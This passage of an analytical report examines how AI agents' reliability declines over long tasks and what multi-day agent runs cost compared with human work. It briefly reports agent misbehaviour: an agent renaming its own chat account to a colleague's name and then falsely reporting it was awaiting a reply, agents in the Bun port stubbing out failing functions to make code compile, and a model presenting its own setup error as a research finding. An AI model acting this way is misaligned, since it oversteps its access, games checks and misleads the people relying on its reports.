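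Zhao applied this to both of METR's public data sets, and no model's 95% interval lay entirely above two. The data therefore no longer give evidence of a falling hazard, though they don't rule one out. In the older set, the five models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes had factors between 1.2 and 1.4, and all five intervals lay below two. For GPT-5, two successes on a task were as likely as one success on a task 23% longer.

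These five results come from pairs of runs in different batches, at least an hour apart. Runs that start together can fail together, for example when the shared infrastructure breaks, which would make the hazard seem to rise. The newer data set gives weaker results. Only five of its leading models had enough pairs of this kind, and three of those had intervals entirely below two. When Zhao used all pairs but kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below two.

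The calculation also assumes that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones, and that a 10-hour task resembles the first half of a 20-hour task. The second assumption is doubtful, because GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If every task were like that, two runs would always agree, the factor would be one, and the formula would give an extremely steep rise in the hazard. But the runs could agree because some tasks need a skill the agent lacks, and because the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to which tasks those are. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit both explanations.

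Agents are more consistent across repeated runs than the half-life model implies. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas it would be four times shorter under the constant hazard that the half-life model assumes.

### Following errors step by step

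Researchers have to follow an agent through a task, or vary the length of the same task, to see how risk changes along the way. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did both, recording 10,664 runs of nine models on simple artificial tasks. In one task, the agent must reach a target several links along a hidden chain, and it can find each link only by inspecting the one before. All nine models are older or smaller ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's agents perform.

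Seven of the nine models succeeded in every run with two links, but none succeeded in more than a third of the runs with sixteen. Mittal concludes that success follows a "geometric law": if each step succeeds with probability *r*, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r* to the power *H*. This is Ord's constant hazard, counted in steps instead of minutes. The geometric law fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

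On the hidden chain, some models' success rates fell faster than the geometric law predicts. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links and 13% with sixteen, where the law predicts 76%. Mittal's projections to well-known benchmarks do not follow the law either. They give 42% success over eight steps for an average *r* of 0.61, but 0.61 to the eighth power is 2%.

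Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard, the chance that a run that is still correct makes its first error. But these averages include runs that had already gone wrong. When steps depend on earlier ones, an early mistake makes later steps wrong too, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. The figures are better evidence that agents seldom recover from mistakes.

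Mittal also tested whether agents fail because they have more text to keep track of. With the full history available, the odds of success fell by about a third each time the number of steps doubled. When Mittal cut the history short, the odds halved with each doubling. Giving all the instructions in a single message barely changed the rate of decline. Shortening the history to save money can therefore make long runs less reliable, probably because the agent loses results it still needs.

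*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines where errors enter and what happens to them. In one run, in a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run failed, and renaming the account was also misbehaviour.

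For their main study, Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure first appeared at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the agents' records contained evidence against the error before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool detected a problem in 31% of all runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Often the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

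These numbers make recovery look rarer than it is, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out agents that caught their mistake and finished the job. The annotations are also a model's judgments, although in 59% of the runs with human labels, the model placed the error within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked.

The early errors may not mean that the hazard falls, because failed runs can continue long after the error, as with the 81 turns of waiting. An error 18% of the way through a run may therefore have come much later in the work itself. Without this effect, the early errors would suggest a falling hazard, since under a constant hazard half of the failed runs would have gone wrong by the 18% mark only if about 98% of all runs on those tasks failed.

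For someone supervising a long run, the delay between the error and its visible effect matters more than the exact shape of the hazard. The median delay was two thirds of the run, so an agent can spend most of its time and budget building on a mistake. Saving the agent's state at intervals solves only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

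### What another doubling does for reliability

Each doubling of the 50% horizon reduces the failure rate on a fixed task, but slowly. Once failures are rare, a doubling divides the rate by 2 if the hazard is constant, by 1.8 on the logistic curve with a β of 0.86, and by 1.5 on the Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6. Three doublings would cut the failure rate from 50% to 8% with a constant hazard, 14% on the logistic curve, and 18% on the Weibull curve.

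An agent that fails half of all 40-hour tasks would need about six doublings to fail only 1% of them with a constant hazard, eight on the logistic curve and ten on the Weibull curve. At the November rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22, 28 or 37 months.

Those dates depend on the curve keeping its shape as agents improve. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow roughly the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons. Its March analysis gives this some support, because logistic curves that shared one slope across all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than curves with a separate slope for each model. If all models share a slope, the horizons at every success rate double at the same pace.

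OpenAI's internal figures suggest the opposite. The slope of the rough curves through them fell from 1.0 in March to 0.66 in October, and at 0.66 the 99% horizon is only about a thousandth of the 50% horizon. Extending the curves gives a 99% horizon that shrank from 30 seconds to 8, but two points per curve are too few to establish anything so far from the data. Measuring the agents' success on many short, routine jobs would show whether their reliability is improving.

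## What it costs to run an agent for days

The longer an agent runs, the more it costs and the more likely it is to fail. Most of the cost is for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Developers sell access to their models at a price per million tokens, called the API price. They charge most for tokens the model writes, less for new text it reads, and least for text it has read shortly before.

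### Why agents read far more than they write

A language model retains nothing between steps, so before each action, such as running a command, the agent's software has to send it the whole history of the run along with the latest result. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 200,000 at the hundredth. Over *N* steps it reads about 1,000 × *N*² tokens in total, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens read.

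Caching and compaction keep this affordable. Caching stores the results of processing earlier text, so reading it again costs perhaps a tenth as much. Compaction replaces the history with a short summary whenever it nears the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. The total amount of text read then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Epoch AI uses compaction in MirrorCode so that runs can continue past that limit. But a summary leaves out details, and shortening the history made agents less reliable in Mittal's experiments.

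*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in May. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. Translating the 535,000 lines of code took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at API prices. Sumner lists the token counts but not the prices. The counts give that total at $10 per million tokens for new input, $50 for output and $1 for cached input.

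The same prices give the cost of a smaller job. Suppose one agent works for three days on a computer rented at 50 cents an hour and takes one step a minute, or 4,320 steps in all. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of results. Whenever the history reaches 200,000 tokens, the model compresses it into a 20,000-token summary, which happens 48 times. The model therefore reads an average of about 110,000 tokens per step.

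| | Price per million tokens | One agent, three days | Bun port, up to 64 agents, 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading earlier text | $1 | 475 million tokens, $475 | 72 billion tokens, $72,000 |
| Reading new text | $10 | 9.6 million tokens, $96 | 5.9 billion tokens, $59,000 |
| Writing | $50 | 3.1 million tokens, $156 | 690 million tokens, $34,500 |
| Rented computer | | $36 | Not in the total |
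| Total | | $763 | $165,500 |

The three-day run costs about $250 a day, and more than 60% of that pays for re-reading. Without caching, the run would cost about $5,000. With caching but no compaction, re-reading alone would cost $18,700, assuming the model could take in the whole history.

The cost depends much more on how many steps the agent takes than on how long it runs. An agent that took a step every 20 seconds would cost nearly three times as much over the same three days, and one that spent most of its time waiting for slow tests would cost very little. This may be why the 14-hour gotree run in MirrorCode cost $18 an hour, while the 19-day run cost less than $6.

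The Bun port cost so much mainly because many agents worked at once. Sixty-four agents running for 11 days would add up to about 16,900 agent-hours. Each agent-hour would then cost just under $10, which is close to the hourly cost of the three-day run. New text made up 8% of what the Bun agents read, compared with 2% in the three-day example, probably because each new agent has to read its instructions and the relevant code.

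For every agent that wrote code, two others looked for bugs in it and a fourth applied the corrections, so the bill includes a lot of checking that a customer would otherwise pay people to do. It leaves out the cost of the computers that ran Bun's own tests, which was a much bigger expense than in the three-day example. A full round of tests had 142 parts spread over six kinds of computer, and Bun's servers ran 135 full or partial rounds.

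### Four projects and their bills

Of the best-documented projects, only Gotree, at $251, cost hundreds of dollars. Even that is far more than most tests of coding agents allow. Epoch AI says many cap spending at about $1 to $10 per task. MirrorCode's current leaderboard gives each model three attempts per task, each with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. The 19-day, $2,600 run must therefore have come from the original tests, which had no time limit.

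The $251 also excludes the work of specifying the program. MirrorCode agents can run the original program any number of times, read its documentation and try sample tests. Epoch AI then scores the result on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent has never seen. A customer who wants a copy of an existing program may already have most of these materials, but one who wants something new has to write the documentation and tests or pay someone to.

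The vinext project was also cheap. According to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, one engineer and Claude took about a week in early 2026 to build vinext, a replacement for the website framework Next.js. Vinext covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface and cost about $1,100 in tokens over more than 800 sessions. At $100 an hour, a 40-hour week of the engineer's time would have cost $4,000, nearly four times as much as the tokens.

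GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent cost about a hundred times as much. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work using agents. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the same work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

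The Bun port cost more still, only partly because it was larger than gotree. It cost about 31 cents per line of original code, compared with less than 2 cents for gotree. Bun's agents used a newer model, reviewed every line twice, and had to produce software that millions of people could safely use.

Sumner spent about three hours planning the port with Claude and then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the first full attempt, agents sharing a folder began to interfere with one another's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused the problem. Later, when the agents had to make the code compile, they replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. They stopped doing this within hours after Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.

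The new version passed all of Bun's tests on every platform before Sumner merged it. Users and developers have since found 19 faults that the port introduced, and the team has fixed them all. The new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, and Anthropic has used it in Claude Code, its coding agent, since June.

### The cost of replacing an hour of human work

Dividing the AI bill by the hours people would have needed lets us compare projects of very different sizes. The table assumes a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year. For GitHub it also assumes a team of five, because the estimate of one or two years does not include a team size.

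| Project | Running time | AI bill | People during the work | Estimated human work | AI bill per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | 14 hours | $251 | None | 2 to 17 weeks | $0.37 to $3.14 |
| vinext | About a week | $1,100 | One engineer | No estimate | |
| GitHub Copilot agent | 3.5 months | $120,000 | One engineer and a team | A team for 1 to 2 years | $6 to $12 |
| Bun | 11 days | $165,000 | One engineer | Three engineers for a year | $27.50 |

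None of these figures includes supervision. If Sumner worked ten hours a day at $100 an hour, his time adds $11,000 to the cost of the Bun port, bringing it to about $29 per human hour. GitHub's engineer would have cost about $60,000 over three and a half months, half as much as the AI bill. That raises GitHub's range to $9 to $18, not counting the rest of the team. Supervision is therefore a small part of the cost when many agents finish in days, but a large part when a project lasts months or uses few tokens.

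Bun looks much more expensive than gotree partly because the two estimates count different people's hours. Sumner's three engineers already know Bun's code well, while Epoch AI's engineer starts without having seen gotree's code. If newcomers to Bun were 5 to 18 times slower than its maintainers, as newcomers to METR's code were, Bun's agents would have cost between $1.50 and $5.50 per hour of a newcomer's work, not far from gotree's cost. But Bun's owners would have used their own engineers, so the relevant figure for them is $27.50 per hour.

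For its $165,000, Anthropic got a more stable program. The port didn't save the $600,000 that three engineers would cost for a year at $100 an hour, because the company had never planned to spend that money. Sumner writes that Bun would never have stopped other development for a year to do the port by hand, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time.

The bill for a finished run also leaves out later costs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) treats the total cost of software built with agents as the sum of the costs of building it, verifying it, moving to it, and hosting and maintaining it each month, plus the expected cost of its failures. The paper does not estimate these costs, but Bun has incurred some of them. After the merge, the team went through 11 rounds of security review and set up constant automated testing, and people still review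 the fixes that Claude proposes.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year. The pace varies widely between tests. On one set of PhD-level science questions, the cost of scoring 75% fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) gives a lower range, taken from earlier Epoch AI work on difficult mathematics problems.

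Buyers get these savings if they keep the same job and switch to a cheaper model once one can do it. Buyers who always give the best model the longest task it can handle may see their bills rise. At METR's November rate, the 50% time horizon grows about tenfold a year. If token use grows in proportion to task length and the best model's price per token stays the same, a run at the horizon costs about ten times as much after a year. The cost per hour that the task would take a human stays the same, because the task is also about ten times as long.

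People are also giving agents more to do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A customer's total spending can therefore grow quickly even as each task gets cheaper.

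### Are agents getting more expensive relative to people?

In December 2025, Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's trend doesn't measure the cost of longer tasks. He proposed measuring an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the number of hours the task takes a human. If the horizon and the cost of reaching it both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the best agents become less competitive with people, and useful automation arrives later than METR's chart suggests.

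Ord estimated hourly costs from a METR chart of how each model's horizon grew and then levelled off as its spending limit rose. At their most economical points, the models cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 an hour for the human engineers. Reaching the longest possible horizon was much more expensive. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

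Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He warned that the chart covered few models, and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from the prices of the older o1, so the true costs might be several times lower.

A later analysis of METR's individual runs reached the opposite conclusion. Successful runs near the 50% horizon cost about 3% as much as human work, and this share had not risen as models improved. Capping AI spending at 1/4 or even 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed the horizon's growth, and it still doubled about every three months. Counting failed runs made some of OpenAI's older reasoning models look more expensive, but cost relative to human work still showed no upward trend.

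The two results differ largely because Ord divided a spending limit by the model's horizon, and that limit can cover tasks much longer than the horizon. METR's chart applies the same limit to every task, so raising it lets a model finish some of these longer tasks, which raises its horizon. Ord's method then divides a limit high enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of perhaps an hour and a half. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the limit Ord's method would use for a horizon in that range is more than $10.

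The run-level analysis is the better guide to what a typical success costs. It may understate agents' absolute costs, because they tend to succeed on the tasks that need the fewest tokens, but this matters less for the trend. Gotree cost between 0.4% and 3% as much as a $100-an-hour engineer, which fits the low estimate. Bun's 27% shows that real projects can cost far more than benchmark runs when they need heavy review and people who know the code are available. To tell whether hourly costs are rising, we would need bills for similar work from several generations of models, which neither project provides.

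### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at API prices, and that researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. That is about one and a half times the daily cost of the whole Bun port.

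If a researcher costs OpenAI $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, the median user's agents add 15% to that. At the 90th percentile, the agents cost 1.75 times as much as the researcher, and for the heaviest users they cost nearly six times as much. If a researcher costs $500,000 instead, these ratios double. OpenAI's actual costs are probably lower than its API prices, but computers that run agents for its researchers cannot serve customers or train models at the same time.

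OpenAI's agents also seem to cost more per hour than Bun's. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour, or about 25 agent-hours a day per researcher. If half the researchers used at least $600 a day and a tenth used at least $7,000, the average was at least $940, or about $38 per agent-hour. That is nearly four times the figure for Bun. OpenAI's agents may take more steps per hour or use more expensive settings. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's usage data are incomplete.

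High spending does not show how much human work the agents replace. OpenAI's agents still fail on many longer tasks, and over the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that succeeded. The researchers' time adds to the cost, and nobody has published how many hours they spend supervising. Without that number and the hours of work saved, we cannot convert OpenAI's bills into a cost per hour of human work like those for gotree and Bun.

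Spending at OpenAI has also been growing much faster than the time horizon. Emberson values researchers' agent use at API prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, so the growth reflects more use, more expensive models or both. This pace cannot last long, because twelve doublings, about a year's worth, would take the median researcher from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day.

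## When an agent that fails half the time still saves money

A buyer can decide whether to use an agent on a particular job by comparing the cost of having a person do it with the cost of letting an agent try first and calling in a person if the agent fails. The buyer does not need to know how much human work agents replace overall.

### The break-even success rate

Let *c* be the cost of the run, *v* the cost of checking its result, *p* the agent's chance of success, and *W* the cost of having a person do the whole job. The buyer pays for the run and the check every time, but pays the person only after a failure, so the expected cost is:

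$$C = c + v + (1-p)W$$

A job that takes an engineer a week at $100 an hour costs $4,000 by hand. If an agent's run costs $300, checking the result takes half a day and costs $400, and the agent succeeds half the time, the expected cost is $300 + $400 + $2,000, or $2,700. The $2,000 is the 50% chance of having to do the job by hand anyway. The buyer saves $1,300 on average.

The agent saves money whenever *pW* is greater than *c* + *v*, so the break-even success rate is (*c* + *v*)/*W*, or 17.5% in this example. An agent that failed four times in five would still save an average of $100 per job. If runs were free, the break-even rate would fall only to 10%, because the buyer would still have to pay for checking.

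The price of the run matters more for small jobs. A half-hour office errand costs $50 by hand, so an agent that costs $1 to run and $5 to check breaks even if it succeeds 12% of the time. If a run with a better model cost $20, it would have to succeed half the time. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

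Whether the agent saves money also depends on whose time it replaces. On METR's own code, maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers. If the $4,000 is a newcomer's week and the agent replaces a maintainer who is five times faster, *W* falls to $800 and the break-even rate rises to 87.5%. If the maintainer is 18 times faster, *W* is about $220, which is less than the combined cost of the run and the check, so the agent would lose money even if it never failed. A maintainer could probably check the result faster too, which would lower the break-even rate, but a firm with experts to spare still has much less to gain from agents than one without them.

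### Failures that nobody notices

So far the buyer has recognised every failure. Let *m* be the share of failed runs that they accept by mistake, and *D* the average damage from relying on one of these bad results, including the cost of putting it right. The expected cost becomes:

$$C = c + v + (1-p)\big[(1-m)W + mD\big]$$

Here *D* covers only the buyer's own losses, not harm to other people. If the buyer misses one failure in ten, 5% of all runs in the example end in an unnoticed failure. The expected cost is then $2,500 plus 5% of *D*, and the saving disappears when *D* reaches $30,000, or seven and a half times the price of the job.

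The table gives this threshold for other success rates and other shares of missed failures, with the same costs.

| Agent's success rate | 1% of failures missed | 10% missed | 50% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $44,000 | $8,000 | $4,800 |
| 50% | $264,000 | $30,000 | $9,200 |
| 80% | $1,254,000 | $129,000 | $29,000 |

Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% more than quadruples the threshold in the 10% column, because the agent saves more money and produces fewer failures that the buyer could miss. Checking the work more carefully has an even larger effect. When the agent succeeds half the time, a buyer who misses 1% of failures can tolerate almost 30 times as much damage as one who misses half.

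Sometimes the cheapest choice is not to check. The buyer saves $400 per run but accepts every failure, for an expected cost of $300 plus half of *D*. This is cheaper than checking as long as *D* is below about $4,900. An unnoticed mistake in an internal draft may well cost less than that, but one in a payroll system would probably cost more.

Checks can also reject good work. In an analysis of coding evaluations, OpenAI explains that when programmers write tests to confirm one specific change, those tests can fail solutions that work in another way. If a check rejected a tenth of the good results in the example, the buyer would pay a person an average of $200 per run to redo work that was already fine, which is half the cost of the check itself.

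### What a second run is worth

When a run fails, the buyer can pay for another run before turning to a person. If runs are independent, a second one raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. The buyer spends $700 on the first run and its check, another $700 half the time, and $4,000 on a person a quarter of the time. The average is $2,050, $650 less than with a single run.

But repeated runs of the same task usually have the same result. Suppose the agent in the example is like GPT-5 near its time horizon: it always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and has an even chance on each of the rest. One run still succeeds half the time, but a second run raises the success rate only to 58%. The buyer needs the second run and check half the time, so they cost $350 on average, but they save only $333 of human work.

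A retry, like a first run, is worth paying for if its chance of success, given any earlier failures, is above the break-even rate of 17.5%. In the example, this chance falls from 50% on the first run to 17% on the second and 10% on the third, because each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task.

The second run may be worth even less. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.86, the 23% figure for GPT-5 in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* implies that about 46% of pairs of runs at the 50% horizon succeed both times. Since half of all runs succeed, only about 4% of pairs have a failure followed by a success. A second run would therefore succeed after about 9% of first failures, roughly half the rate the buyer in the example needs.

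Cheap checking makes retries more attractive. If an automatic test could check the result for free, a retry would cost only $300 and would pay off if its chance of success were above 7.5%. With the three kinds of task above, the buyer should stop after three runs, at an average total cost of $2,075. If runs were independent, the buyer could retry until one succeeded and spend only $600 on average. Cost estimates that assume a buyer can repeat a cheap run until it works can therefore be far too low.

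"Never" here means never in a handful of runs. METR launches six runs per task, and an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six about half the time. A $300 retry with that chance saves $400 of human work on average, so it is worth it if checking is free but not if checking costs $400.

Agreement between runs also helps buyers with recurring work. In the example, an agent that has completed a task once has an 83% chance of completing it the next time. If the buyer could recognise the hopeless third of tasks in advance and give it straight to a person, they would save another $233 per task on average, which no number of retries would achieve. Keeping records of which jobs agents have done well is therefore worth some effort.

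Buyers can also change something between runs, such as by correcting the instructions or using a different model, though a different model may share the same weakness. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, tested how well agents follow business policies. When two models from different developers both failed a task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. This is a reason not to accept an answer just because two models gave it. A second model may still be worth trying, because these figures don't measure how often it succeeded where the first had failed.

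### Cost-of-pass

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) compare models by the cost of repeated attempts. A model's cost-of-pass on a problem is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it is correct, so a $300 run with an even chance of success has a cost-of-pass of $600. If the model can never solve the problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite. The researchers also include human experts, whom they assume to be almost always right, and call the lowest cost-of-pass for each problem the frontier cost-of-pass.

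The formula assumes independent attempts, but applying it to one problem at a time avoids much of the trouble with retries. In the example with three kinds of task, the cheapest option costs $300 where the agent always succeeds, $600 where it succeeds half the time, and $4,000 where it never succeeds and a person has to do the work. The average is $1,633. Dividing $300 by the overall success rate of 50% gives only $600, which is far too low because it assumes that retrying would eventually solve the tasks the agent can never do. The $1,633 figure still assumes that the buyer knows which option is cheapest for each task.

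Erol and colleagues compared models released from 2024 to early 2025 on problems with known answers, and found that which model was the best value depended on the type of problem. For adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer from OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much as one from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the small model was nearly useless. Using it and having a human expert solve the problems it couldn't cost an average of $15.33 per problem, compared with $2.85 for o1.

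They also tested two common ways of spending more on each answer. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. In self-refinement, it criticises and revises its own answer. The small gains in accuracy rarely justified the extra cost. One would expect this if repeated runs mostly agree. Today's models may benefit more from revision than the ones in the study did.

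Cost-of-pass leaves out the cost of checking because these problems come with an answer key. It is therefore a good guide for work with a reliable automatic test. For other work, the buyer has to add the checking cost *v* to every attempt, and *v* can be much larger than *c*.

### A real estimate of checking costs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured both costs on office work. It is OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. For the 220 tasks OpenAI made public, other experts compared the models' results with a professional's without knowing which was which.

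On average, a task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361. Reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 was the best model in the cost comparison. It cost less than a dollar per task and beat the professional 39% of the time. The researchers used the same formula as in the example above, in which a person does the task whenever the model's work is not good enough.

| Model | Rate of beating the professional | Human cost ÷ model's price alone | Human cost ÷ cost with one try, review and redo | Human cost ÷ cost with unlimited tries |
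|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 alone was 474 times cheaper than a professional, but after the cost of reviewing its work and redoing the failures, it saved only about $54 per task, or 15%. The break-even success rate was about 24%. GPT-4o fell below that, so using it lost money even though it was almost free to run. Lower token prices would hardly have increased the savings from GPT-5, because review cost more than a hundred times as much as running the model. If someone reviewed every result, even a model that always beat the professional would have cut the cost only to about a quarter of the professional's.

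The last column is probably too optimistic about retries, because Patwardhan and colleagues assume that every try is as likely to succeed as the first. They argue that the calculation is too pessimistic about the models, because a professional would correct the instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing. Both effects are real, but nobody can say which is larger without repeated tries by the same professionals. The calculation also leaves out any review of the professional's own work. If that work also needed an $86 review, GPT-5's saving would rise from $54 to about $88 per task.

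The standard of success matters more than either of these points. To count as a success, a model had to beat an experienced professional, but a buyer may accept less. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing results most often called them acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. By those ratings, at most 18% of all GPT-5's results were unfit for use, and a buyer who accepted the rest would have paid about $150 per task instead of $361.

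These estimates leave out two costs. The first is the work of explaining the task, since the GDPval instructions contain all the context a professional would need. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, often because it could not work out the missing context. The second is the damage from very bad results. Experts called about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or just under 2% of all its results, catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed result would wipe out the $54 saving. How often reviewers would miss them is unknown, but two experts comparing the same pair of results agreed only 71% of the time.

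### How much of the output people can use

The success rate in these formulas must be the share of results the buyer would accept, and passing a benchmark's tests is often a lower standard. In a March study, METR (2026) examined code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions. After allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimates that they would have refused to merge about half of the contributions that passed the tests.

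daily.dev puts the average gap between the test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rate at 24 percentage points. Some of the rejected contributions were merely badly written, but others broke unrelated code or did not do the main thing the task required. A buyer could live with some untidy code, at least for a while. Broken code is an ordinary failure that the tests missed.

In the $4,000 example, suppose half the runs pass the tests but only half of those are acceptable. The true success rate is then 25%, and the tests miss a third of all failures. If the tests are free, a buyer who relies on them alone pays an average of $2,300 plus a quarter of *D*, the cost of an unnoticed failure. If an expert also reviews the runs that pass, for $400 each, the average cost is $3,500. Expert review is therefore cheaper when *D* is more than $4,800. Reviewing only the runs that pass also costs $200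 less per job than reviewing every run, because the tests have already removed half of them.

The agents METR tested date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, they could not respond to the maintainers' comments. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. A round of feedback might have made many of the rejected changes acceptable, but the time maintainers spent giving it would count toward the cost of checking.

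Newer models have the same problem on work that is less like programming. In October, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. The newer models Hong tested in November also fell short.

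Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the final report could easily have believed it, because finding the error required looking at how the experiment was set up. By contrast, a designer could see at a glance that Fable 5.1's chart was cluttered.

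If no result is usable as it stands, *p* is zero, and an agent can save money only if repairing its work is cheaper than starting again. In the example, the run and the check cost $700, so the draft has to save the person at least $700 of work, again 17.5% of the job. A draft that met 65% of Epoch AI's criteria might easily do that. But Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the criteria does not mean doing 65% of the work, since the models may have met the easier ones. If the research idea is promising but the experiment is unusable, the expert may still have to do nearly all the work.

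The test has only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, and its average score somewhat understates how much of Epoch AI's work agents can take on. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task, which Epoch AI now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. The remaining tasks are the ones that models could not yet do.

Success rates are also low but rising on the Remote Labor Index, a larger test of paid work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the index's launch could do 2.5% of the freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. In July, Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge every result. The Decoder reports that agents get up to 24 hours of computing per project, and that a second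 agent criticises the work so that the first can revise it.

With a 15.8% success rate, an agent would lose $68 per job in the example. But if a client could judge an animation in a few minutes, at a cost of $40, the break-even rate would fall to 8.5% and the agent would save nearly $300 per job. The agent could therefore save money on visual work but lose money on financial analysis, even with the same success rate.

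### When checking is cheap

Checking is cheapest when automated tests define exactly what the result should be, as in MirrorCode and the Bun port. A firm can also reuse the tests, so a good set costing $10,000 would add only $100 to the cost of each run if the firm used it for 100 runs.

Checking is expensive when the reviewer has to follow the reasoning behind the result. Malo and colleagues cite a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed one of its calculations was physically invalid. More tests of the same kind might not have found the error, because whoever writes a test has to know what error to look for.

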